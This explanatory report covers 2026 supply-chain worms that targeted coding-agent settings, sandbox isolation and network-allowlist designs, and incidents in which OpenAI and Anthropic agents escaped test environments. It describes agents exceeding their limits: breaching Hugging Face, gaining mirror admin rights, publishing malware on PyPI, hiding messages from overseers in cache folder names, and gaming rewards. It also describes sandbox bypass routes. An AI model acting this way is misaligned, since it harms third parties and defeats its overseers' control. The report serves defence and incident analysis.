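Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* counts more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI. According to SC Media, the packages had over 518 million downloads in total, a figure that reflects their popularity rather than the number of machines that installed a malicious version. OpenAI confirmed that the attack had compromised two employees' devices and stolen a limited amount of credential material.

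The worm stole credentials and added hooks to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code. According to Expel, the hooks ran the malware again whenever the editor started. Removing the infected package was therefore not enough to stop the malware, because the hooks remained in the settings.

Miasma, a related worm, spread through configuration files. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) traces Red Hat's part of the attack to a malicious VS Code extension. Attackers used the extension to take over a GitHub account on 29 May. From that account, they inserted malicious code into 32 npm packages and changed configuration files to infect developers who opened the project folders. Red Hat found no affected products, and its process for publishing its own web console first removes install scripts from packages.

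Phoenix Security's *Miasma NPM Supply Chain Attack* counts 96 malicious versions in two waves on 1 June. It also says the worm reached 116,991 weekly downloads, which overstates the exposure because that is about 700 downloads an hour, and security companies flagged malicious releases within the first hour. But the campaign went well beyond Red Hat. Dataminr lists another 57 npm packages and 73 Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled. On 9 June someone published what they claimed was the worm's complete toolkit, with components aimed at 15 coding agents.

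These settings files are attractive to attackers because developers tend to think of them as preferences, although some can start programs. They are also part of the repository, so a developer or an agent receives them with the code. npm's newer rule against automatic install scripts doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because opening a project doesn't install anything. Reviewing changes to agent settings as carefully as changes to code would have made the attack harder, as would making the settings read-only for everything that runs inside the agent's sandbox.

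### Risky settings in public repositories

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined how projects configure their agents when nobody is attacking them. In September 2026, the researchers scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 contained an assembled agent setup. The others were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions that may come with scripts.

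They found at least one security exposure in 409 of the setups, or 15.4%. The most common was naming an MCP server, a program that gives an agent access to external tools, without specifying its version. The agent may then run different code next month even though nobody has changed the configuration file. This affected 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that used MCP. Other setups gave agents very broad permission in advance, for example to run any Python program without asking.

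Kapner and colleagues found risky settings, not attacks. They did not run the agents, and a sandbox or a company policy could make a broad permission harmless. Their sample also over-represents projects that advertise their use of agents. Even so, fixing the version of an MCP server takes little effort, and a quarter of the projects that could have done this for every server had not.

Fixed versions don't help if the text itself contains malicious instructions. Ox Security studied 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Of the agent skills Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained instructions meant to manipulate an agent, and none ran code on installation or import. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would find nothing in such a skill.

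### Better instructions or a fixed check

One response is to give agents better instructions. Models often have the knowledge they need, and a single sentence of instruction raised Sonnet's refusals from 2 to 10. They can also make judgements that are hard to write down as rules. Every combination in Bagmar and Saraf's study recognized that an installation instruction was out of place in an error message, whereas their hook could detect only that the package was real and had an ordinary name.

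Sharma and colleagues argue instead that only a deterministic check, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, is reliable. They dismiss as weak a published recommendation to tell agents to prefer the latest stable release, but their experiment didn't test such a prompt. A review of incidents by the security organisation OWASP, which SC Media summarises, also concludes that restrictions in prompts cannot reliably contain an agent.

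The prompt experiment provides stronger evidence against relying on instructions. Each prompt helped only with the danger it named, so its author must think of every danger in advance. Even the best prompt missed about 7% of the attacks on sources. If each attempt had that chance of success, an attacker making ten separate attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The attacker can also edit the documentation the agent reads, and may be able to use it to argue against the instructions.

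For questions that a program can look up, such as whether a package exists or which registry it comes from, a fixed check is clearly better than a model's judgment. It needs few resources and doesn't change when someone switches to another model. But a fixed check is not enough on its own, because it consistently repeats any mistake its author made about the system. Kapner and colleagues had to withdraw 62 findings because their scanner applied one of Claude Code's permission rules incorrectly, and a second program written to verify the scanner contained the same error. The sensible arrangement is to let the check decide what the agent may install and to have a model also review the result, without the power to overrule a refusal.

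Neither a security prompt nor the two hooks would have helped much in the first hours of the May worm. The malicious TanStack releases had the right names and came from the official registry, and no database listed them as dangerous until somebody reported them. A cooldown would have blocked releases that new. Without a cooldown, the damage would have depended on which credentials and files the package's code could reach.

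## The first sandboxes and their network allowlists, 2025 to mid-2026

By May 2026 developers who wanted to contain a package's code could choose from about 30 named sandbox projects, according to agent-sandbox (2026), itself a sandbox project. Most people seem not to have used any of them. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 users of coding agents. Of these, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had, including 21 who had never considered it. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among other developers. People who had tried a sandbox complained most often about networking and about having to set up all their tools again.

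### Four kinds of isolation

Programs open files, start other programs and send network traffic by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sandboxes with the least overhead have the kernel enforce rules on one process and everything it starts. Linux has three main facilities for this. Namespaces give a process its own view of the files, the network and other processes. Landlock limits which files and network ports the process can use, and seccomp blocks system calls the process doesn't need.

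Containers, such as Docker's, combine namespaces with a packaged set of files and limits on memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates their strength as dependent on setup. A container may run with administrator rights and the user's home folder attached, or with read-only files and no network. Either way, its system calls go straight to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape the container.

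gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. Malicious code would have to break gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. According to Anthropic, gVisor costs almost nothing for pure computation but makes simple system calls about twice as slow. Work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Installing npm packages often means writing thousands of small files, so it is likely to be one of the slower tasks.

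A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Micro-VMs leave out most of the simulated devices, which makes them faster and leaves less for an attacker to exploit. Firecracker, a common micro-VM, starts in under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines aren't automatically safer than gVisor, because the software that simulates the hardware can have flaws too.

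*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares start-up times for all four kinds, but its experiments covered only Docker and the paper's own sandbox, so the other times are best read as rough figures. In the first row, Anthropic is rating its own product.

| Isolation | What separates the agent from the host | Start-up (Wang and Zheng) | Strength (Anthropic) | Performance cost (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
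| Kernel rules on a process | Rules in the shared kernel | 6 to 30 ms | Good | Very low |
| Container | Namespaces and limits in the shared kernel | 300 ms | Depends on setup | Low |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program | 200 ms | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
| Micro-VM | A separate kernel on simulated hardware | 100 ms | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) tests ordinary containers against attacks, then recommends combining a micro-VM with a separate policy on what the agent may do.

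### Sandlock, a sandbox made of kernel rules

Sandlock is a Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It is meant for commands that an agent runs dozens of times a minute, where a container's start-up delay would be noticeable each time.

Sandlock sets some rules before a command starts and makes other checks while it runs. The rules set in advance include which folders the command may read and write. Sandlock passes these to Landlock and seccomp, and the kernel enforces them with almost no overhead. Other checks depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and refers it to a supervisor process outside the sandbox.

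This could let a program present a permitted address to the supervisor, then replace it before the kernel reads it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself.

An agent might run `npm install`, which needs the network, and then the project's tests, which may not. Sandlock can alert the program controlling the agent when the test runner starts, and that program can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on command names as a barrier, because malicious code can rename a tool. Renaming a tool doesn't restore network access once it has been withdrawn, but install scripts will already have run with access.

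Sandlock can also hold back all file changes until the user decides whether to keep them, but it can't take back anything a program has already sent over the network.

On Wang and Zheng's workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. The database Redis ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, but at about 76% of that speed in Docker. Rules for particular hosts raised the time for a short exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds, because the supervisor has to handle each message. This delay hardly matters when a request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

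Sandlock also passed all ten checks of whether it allowed and blocked what its rules specified. These were simple checks by its own developers, not attempts to break out of the sandbox. Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and Wang and Zheng still recommend a micro-VM where hostile users share a machine.

### SideKernel, a micro-VM for a Mac

SideKernel runs Claude Code on a Mac inside a micro-VM with a small Linux kernel. Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and controls everything inside the VM. The user's Claude credentials therefore stay on the Mac, where a small proxy adds them to the agent's requests to the model. The agent can run a command to request a file from outside the project folder, and the user approves or refuses the request outside the sandbox.

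SideKernel has a kill switch that blocks all internet traffic except requests to api.anthropic.com, which Claude needs to work. The user must approve turning the network back on. SideKernel has no allowlist, so a user can't let an agent fetch a new package from a registry without giving it access to the whole internet.

SideKernel shares the project folder between the Mac and the virtual machine in both directions, so the agent can change or delete anything in that folder and the changes appear on the Mac. A worm such as Miasma could therefore spread from the virtual machine to the Mac through the project's editor settings, unless someone reviews them before opening the folder outside the sandbox.

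Prasakis evaluated SideKernel with 23 tests of features related to the complaints in the survey, such as sharing files and keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other micro-VM sandboxes passed 12. Prasakis gives no figures for SideKernel's speed or memory use. The scores are some evidence that SideKernel is convenient, although Prasakis both developed it and chose the tests. They don't show that it is secure, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

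### Controlling the network, step by step

Network control usually begins with default deny, which blocks every connection that no rule allows. A list of forbidden sites would be more convenient, but a malicious package could bypass it by using an address that isn't on the list.

Permitted traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request and forwards it. Many set-ups direct programs to the proxy with the HTTP_PROXY setting. The tools pip, npm and git follow this setting, but a program can ignore it. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser and whose built-in function for web requests ignores the setting by default.

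INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes how one developer forced coding agents to use the proxy. The agents run in a virtual machine whose firewall blocks all outgoing traffic except traffic to the proxy, traffic to local containers, and DNS lookups, which turn host names into addresses. Only an administrator can change the firewall, so the agents must not have administrator rights. A program can still send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

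The container in Anthropic's guide has no network connection, only a socket (a local communication channel) that leads to the proxy. If a program doesn't use the proxy, its connection fails.

Under the simplest rules, the proxy blocks any request whose host name is not on the allowlist. The INNOQ developer needed only 12 entries, including registries for npm and for Gradle, a build tool used mostly with Java. Because most web traffic is encrypted, a simple proxy can read the host name but not the request. Code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted site when it opens the connection, then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection.

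An agent can send data to any host on the network allowlist. Willison (2026) mentions that Anthropic overlooked one such route, a file service at api.anthropic.com. Blocking that host would normally stop Claude Code from working.

Some sandboxes can also limit which programs may contact a host, so that only the package manager can reach a registry. But npm is a JavaScript program that runs on Node.js, so a rule for npm may have to allow Node.js, which would let every other JavaScript program in the sandbox reach the registry too.

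The most precise rules check the method and path of each web request. The method is the type of action, such as GET to fetch something or POST and PUT to send something, and the path identifies a page or file on the host. To read these in encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox must be set to trust the proxy's certificate, and some stop working because they accept only a certificate they already know. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, so the machine it runs on needs protection.

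### Anthropic, Docker and NVIDIA compared

Claude Code's sandbox uses Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how the runtime uses kernel rules on Linux and Seatbelt, a similar facility, on a Mac. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent a micro-VM. NVIDIA's OpenShell combines Landlock and seccomp with a proxy, and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* sets out the rules it accepts.

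| | Anthropic's sandbox in Claude Code | Docker Sandboxes | NVIDIA OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Kernel rules on a process | Micro-VM | Kernel rules on a process |
| Files | Writes in the project folder; reads most of the computer | Shares the project folder | Only the folders on a list |
| New network destination | Asks the user | Blocks it, unless the user chose an open policy | Blocks it |
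| Network rules | By host | By host and port | By host, program, method and path |
| Reads encrypted requests | No, unless the user adds another proxy | Decrypts them, but filters by host | Yes, where a rule requires it |

Docker's network policy has changed over time. According to Docker's *Network policies*, a page from when the feature was experimental, a new sandbox could reach the whole internet but not private networks. The page called this "allowlist mode", the reverse of the usual meaning. It also describes how the proxy decrypts requests so that it can add credentials to them. Later versions have the user choose between open, balanced and locked-down policies when Docker Sandboxes first starts.

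Two of the three tools can run with less protection than the user expects. If Claude Code can't start its sandbox, for example because a required program is missing, it shows a warning and then runs commands without the sandbox. OpenShell similarly continues without Landlock if the kernel doesn't support it. Both have a setting that makes them stop instead, which is worth turning on for an unattended agent because nobody will be there to read the warning. Sandlock does not run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs.

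Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permissions. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can ask to run it outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has disabled that option. The user may approve the request without much thought.

OpenShell has the most precise network rules of the three, but it shares the host's kernel. Docker's virtual machine isolates the agent from the host more strongly, but its rules for outbound traffic are coarser. For an agent that can publish packages, the network rules probably matter more, because the agent can upload to a registry without escaping the sandbox.

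### Does a registry on the allowlist accept uploads?

Docker's earlier page gives an example allowlist for users who want to restrict an agent to package managers. It contains `*.npmjs.org`, `*.pypi.org`, `files.pythonhosted.org`, `*.rubygems.org` and `github.com`. According to the page, the agent can then install dependencies but not access arbitrary internet resources, but the page doesn't mention publishing.

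Python uses different hosts for installing and publishing packages. pip looks up packages at pypi.org and downloads the files from files.pythonhosted.org, while publishing tools send new packages to upload.pypi.org. Under Docker's matching rules, the entry `*.pypi.org` covers every subdomain but not pypi.org itself. As written, the example therefore allows connections to the upload host and blocks the index that pip needs. A user whose installs fail would probably add pypi.org to the list and leave the wildcard in place.

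An allowlist can easily permit downloads from PyPI while blocking uploads. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI coding agent* (2026) gives a PyPI rule that names only pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org. In Docker's current version, a user can keep a wildcard that covers upload.pypi.org and add a rule that denies that host, because a denial always takes priority. Sandlock doesn't accept wildcards, so it avoids the problem.

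npm is harder, because it uses registry.npmjs.org for both directions. `npm install` fetches packages from that host with GET requests, and `npm publish` sends a new version to the same host with a PUT request. No list of hosts can separate them, so the rule has to specify the method.

OpenShell can do this, although the npm rule in its own documentation does not. That example restricts GitHub's programming interface to read-only requests, but for npm it gives only the host, the port and two permitted programs. The proxy therefore forwards npm's traffic without reading the requests, and an agent with a publishing credential could upload a package. Three more lines from the same schema turn it into a rule for downloads only:

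```yaml
network_policies:
  npm_downloads:
    endpoints:
      - host: registry.npmjs.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/npm
      - path: /usr/bin/node
```

The `protocol` line makes the proxy read each request. With `enforce`, the proxy blocks requests that break the rule; with `audit`, it only records them. `read-only` permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, so `npm publish` fails because it sends a PUT request. `npm audit` also fails because it checks for known vulnerabilities by sending a list of packages in a POST request. To allow this check, a user can replace `read-only` with a list of permitted methods and paths.

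A program can still send data out under a read-only rule by putting it in the address it requests. The risk is small with a public registry, because normally only the registry's operator could see those addresses. Codex's option to allow only read-only request methods has the same strengths and the same weakness. Docker's documentation describes rules by host and port only, and Anthropic's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt requests, so users of either would need a second proxy to distinguish npm downloads from uploads.

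### Publishing credentials and new accounts

Development machines often hold credentials for publishing packages. npm can keep tokens in a file named .npmrc, and Python's publishing tools can keep them in .pypirc. Anthropic lists both among the files to keep out of a sandbox, but by default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, which may include those files. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* also warns that sessions can accidentally inherit keys from the environment variables of the user's shell.

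A publishing credential is safest outside the sandbox, where neither a malicious package nor the agent can copy it, whatever instructions the agent has received. Many designs use a proxy to add credentials to requests leaving the sandbox. SideKernel does this for access to the model.

If a proxy adds a publishing token to every request for registry.npmjs.org, the agent can release a package without ever seeing the token. The proxy should hold at most a token for reading private packages. The publishing token should be kept in a separate release job that the agent can't start.

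This protects packages that already exist, but it would not have stopped the RubyGems uploads of May 2026. An agent that can send requests to a registry's website may be able to open an account and get its own credential.

A network rule can prevent an agent from registering on PyPI if it restricts the HTTP method as well as the host. The registration page is on pypi.org, which pip needs, so even the corrected list of Python hosts leaves it reachable. Submitting the registration form takes a POST request, which a read-only rule would block. An internal mirror would remove the agent's connection to the registry.

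### A scoring scheme for sandboxes

With so many combinations of isolation and network rules, the word "sandbox" on its own tells a buyer very little. In March 2026 a developer proposed a way to compare products. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers:

1. isolation from the host;
2. limits on memory, processor time and disk space;
3. access to files;
4. access to the network;
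5. protection of credentials;
6. control of destructive actions;
7. records of what the agent did.

Each layer gets a score for strength from 0 to 4 and one for granularity, or how finely the user can set the rules, from 0 to 3. A third entry lists the systems on which the product runs. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the strength scores:

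| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | |
| 1 | The program can ignore the control | A proxy setting |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could change it | A compulsory proxy |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and the program can't undo it | Landlock |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

The scheme also lists which layers matter for each of seven threats. Protection against data theft requires a strength of at least 2 for files, the network and credentials. The hosted service E2B uses Firecracker, one of the strongest forms of isolation available, and scores 4 for files and 2 for the network. It still fails because it scores only 1 for credentials, as the agent can read secrets directly from its environment. Claude Code's local sandbox scores 3, 3 and 1, and fails for the same reason.

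Users can combine products and take the higher score for each layer. Adding nono, an open-source sandbox with a credential proxy, raises Claude Code's credential score from 1 to 3, so the combination passes. The combined score is valid only if the two products work together without opening a way around either one, which would need testing. georgebuilds says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and calls it "a false sense of security".

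The scores deserve some caution. The first release covered 26 products, but TechRadar's author points out that nearly all the scores came from documentation, not hands-on tests. The scheme also has no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. It scores whether a product keeps records, but not how quickly a person would learn that something was wrong.

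The scheme also does not score whether an agent can publish packages. An allowlist gets a network granularity score of 2 whether or not its entries permit uploads, so two products with the same score could differ on this. Anyone using the scheme for agents that work on packages would have to check upload access separately for each registry.

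## Agents reach the internet and publish packages, May to July 2026

In three incidents in 2026, agents reached the internet or uploaded malicious packages to a public registry while OpenAI or Anthropic was training or testing them. Neither company had told its agents to attack anyone real. In each case, the affected service had to respond before hearing from the agents' developer.

### RubyGems: a registry as a way to read websites

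The agents that flooded RubyGems in May appear to have been looking for public documents, mostly from British local councils. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) date the first package to 5 May and count more than 2,000 uploads on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed registration on 12 May, removed more than 500 malicious packages the next day and reopened registration on 16 May. That ended the flood, but the agents uploaded five more packages in late May and another 83 on 18 June.

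The agents bypassed RubyGems' email confirmation for new users and opened many accounts. They also exploited RubyDoc, which ran a package's scripts while building its documentation. La Opinión's *OpenAI suma otro incidente de seguridad tras el ataque de sus agentes* (2026) reports that the agents put the pages RubyDoc fetched for them into new packages and uploaded these to RubyGems, using it as storage. If RubyDoc had built documentation without network access, it could not have fetched those pages.

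The researchers had to infer who was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine attributes their report to the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit that had just investigated a similar takeover of a little-known German wiki. Hundreds of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen those names. A detection program classified some of the packages as entirely machine-written, but that doesn't identify which company's agents wrote them. The overlap with the wiki incident is better evidence, because the agents in both incidents used the same retrieval methods and accessed 49 of the same files. Willison (2026) finds this resemblance the most convincing point because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

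OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own and said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet. La Opinión reports that this happened during a training run. This suggests that the agents went through RubyDoc because they couldn't open the pages directly. The researchers also reported that on 12 May agents tried to steal other users' API keys, which can be used to publish packages. This finding is more serious, but OpenAI didn't mention it in its statement.

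The attempt relied on a flaw that RubyGems patched more than two months later. TechRadar reports that the RubyGems team agreed the method could have worked under narrow conditions but found no evidence that anyone had obtained a key this way. The researchers can't rule it out. With a stolen key, the agents could have published new versions of packages that people already used. That would have been far more dangerous than publishing thousands of new packages that hardly anyone had a reason to install.

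It is also unproven whether OpenAI knew about the attack before September. The researchers understand from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI never told them it was responsible. Willison thinks OpenAI either couldn't find the attack in its own logs or found it and kept quiet, and he considers both bad. In the wiki case, Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees had known about the agents for weeks, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. That makes it easier to believe that OpenAI also found the RubyGems attack and kept quiet, but it is not evidence about that attack.

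### PyPI: a package published during a test

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI while trying to win a security exercise. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the exercise as a capture-the-flag test, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the model could search and told it that it had no internet access. In fact, the test machines could reach the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercise.

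During the exercise, Mythos 5 found instructions telling the fictional company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company to install it. Slopsquatting also exploits attempts to install packages that don't exist, but in this case the agent was the attacker.

To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It searched for a free number, then for money, including cryptocurrency, to pay for one, before it found an email provider with fewer requirements. Early on, it had reasoned that uploading malware to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026.

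The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked its credentials to the model while installing the package. The model used them to get into the company's live database.

Anthropic published a follow-up on 9 September with more detail and some corrections. Mythos 5 had uploaded three versions of a single package and was preparing a second package when its session ran out of time. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to see what they do. If so, no ordinary Python user ran the malware, and the known harm was to a company whose scanner wrongly left credentials within reach of the packages it tested.

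The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* notes that Anthropic has not said when the upload took place. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, names the package as mlflow-ui and says a member of an online group that searches the web for traces of AI agents identified it. Anthropic credits PyPI's automatic security systems with stopping the package, while the headline of Hakan's newspaper story credits a man in Vienna. Both may have played a part.

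Anthropic noticed nothing until 23 July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. Within a day, it found the PyPI upload and two other break-ins. In August, while gathering records for an outside investigation, it found a fourth break-in, from January, among runs the first search had missed. A much wider search after that found nothing else as serious. A simple control had failed because nobody had checked that the test machines were offline. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the UK AI Security Institute saw the same model try to get malicious code into a real open-source project in July.

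### OpenAI's package mirror: two routes out

OpenAI had put more work into isolation. Its containers for training and testing had no direct internet access, although some could fetch web pages through a controlled cache. The containers installed packages from OpenAI's internal mirror, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. The mirror accepted files from agents, had a route to the internet, and gave many of the containers the same credential.

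OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives the sequence of events:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote their first known file to the mirror | |
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and the forbidden access |
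| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over the mirror | |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Traced an alert to a security test, but let the test continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | |
| 5–6 July | | Took the mirror offline, then rebuilt it with new restrictions |
| 7 July | | Resumed security tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
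| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Took over machines in OpenAI's research systems | Stopped the test and made the connection to Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the breach. The people who investigated it identified the main problem, which was that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff still advised against stopping the test because they saw no need. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts, which expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the breach.

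After the outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of the mirror. It removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the functions the agents had exploited, and restricted the kinds of requests they could send. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't know what the other team had seen in May and didn't recognize the significance of the message board.

The rebuilt mirror came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again less than two days later, just after midnight on 8 July. The rebuild had fixed the known flaws, but the mirror could still contact the internet, so the agents needed only one more flaw, and they found one that JFrog hadn't known about either. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this environment as part of a wider redesign of its networks.

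The second message board also shows that agents with supposedly "read-only" access to a package mirror can still use it to communicate. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents now wrote their messages as the names of folders in the mirror's cache, which required only the permissions needed to install packages. Even before they sent messages, agents could see in the cache which packages others were fetching. To prevent such communication, the mirror would have to refuse requests to create folders and hide each agent's activity from the others.

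About 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They began with user credentials that people had accidentally made public, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset and posted for the others. They then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They also changed a private repository and triggered its automated build, but the change never reached a release.

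Agents also used packages to attack the mirror itself. In one attack, they made the mirror store their own container image under the name of a trusted one, so any machine requesting the trusted image could have received theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. In another, they had the mirror fetch a specially made Ruby package, which let them run code on the mirror and steal the key it used to sign administrator credentials. Mirrors often have to open packages to index them, so a malicious package can harm a mirror before anyone installs it.

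Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files while following up an alert about its own systems. Fortune (2026) judges OpenAI's monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the people running the tests, and OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

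### Tasks that no agent could complete

Most of the agents that started looking for a way out had tasks they couldn't complete by permitted means. On 8 May, one had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach without internet access. It spent a long time looking for another way, and tried and failed to make the mirror fetch the files. Four days later, an agent that couldn't get a protein database file it needed left the first note on the message board. OpenAI hadn't intended to set either agent an impossible task.

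The later tests used ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. METR explains that others are impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited, which the test's designers did not always know. An agent could pass these impossible tasks only by cheating.

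OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. Based on the agents' messages, METR thinks they attacked it mainly to find out how the scoring worked. METR says that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to all their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check their logs and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR knows, the program made no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers. METR's explanation of the motive seems more reliable than OpenAI's because it accounts for why the attack continued after the agents had the answers. However, METR had to leave much of the reading of the messages to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

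Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation for why agents used the board. METR says the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the tasks were spread evenly, about 4,400 agents would have had an unsolved task, several times the number that used the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join when it let them reason longer. That may be partly because hard tasks take longer, but a long run also gives an agent more time to find the board.

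The attack was led by an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and its training had also encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and received the reward for a correct solution. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time there. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the model's training runs.

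Blocked tasks also contributed to the incidents at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and failed. That suggests giving every agent a way to report that a task is broken and stop, which would be an easy precaution. It would not help with an agent that has learned never to give up, so developers would also have to stop rewarding solutions found by forbidden means.

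The agents on RubyGems were probably also trying to reach pages that their environment blocked, but this is less clear because their reasoning is not public.

### Was it the sandbox or the model?

OpenAI treats the Hugging Face breach as a failure of both security and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Others blame security almost entirely. In the opinion article mentioned earlier, Coder's chief executive blames a badly built sandbox, though his company sells products for running agents safely and so benefits from that diagnosis. McKerchar wrote *When AI doesn't know the target is real* for Sophos, which also sells security products. He calls the breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practices still determine the outcome.

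They have a good case, because security staff would have recognised a shared credential, a mirror with a route to the internet and an alert that led to nothing as mistakes before anyone had a coding agent. At Anthropic, the internet connection was simply open. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

The agents in OpenAI's sandbox found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product and regained internet access within two days of a repair. The sandbox would have been adequate for ordinary software, but it did not contain these agents. METR found that some agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that one safety researcher thinks OpenAI's findings point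 to deeper problems with the technology, perhaps at other companies as well.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline and appeared to believe that everything they found was simulated. It withdrew that assessment in September, saying it had relied too much on the models' own account of what they believed. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

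The change is based on experiments with the record of the PyPI run. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from that run, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% of them as real.

Anthropic then restarted the run from two early points with added signs that the internet was real. At the second point, just before the model committed to uploading the package, these signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions barely changed. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of runs.

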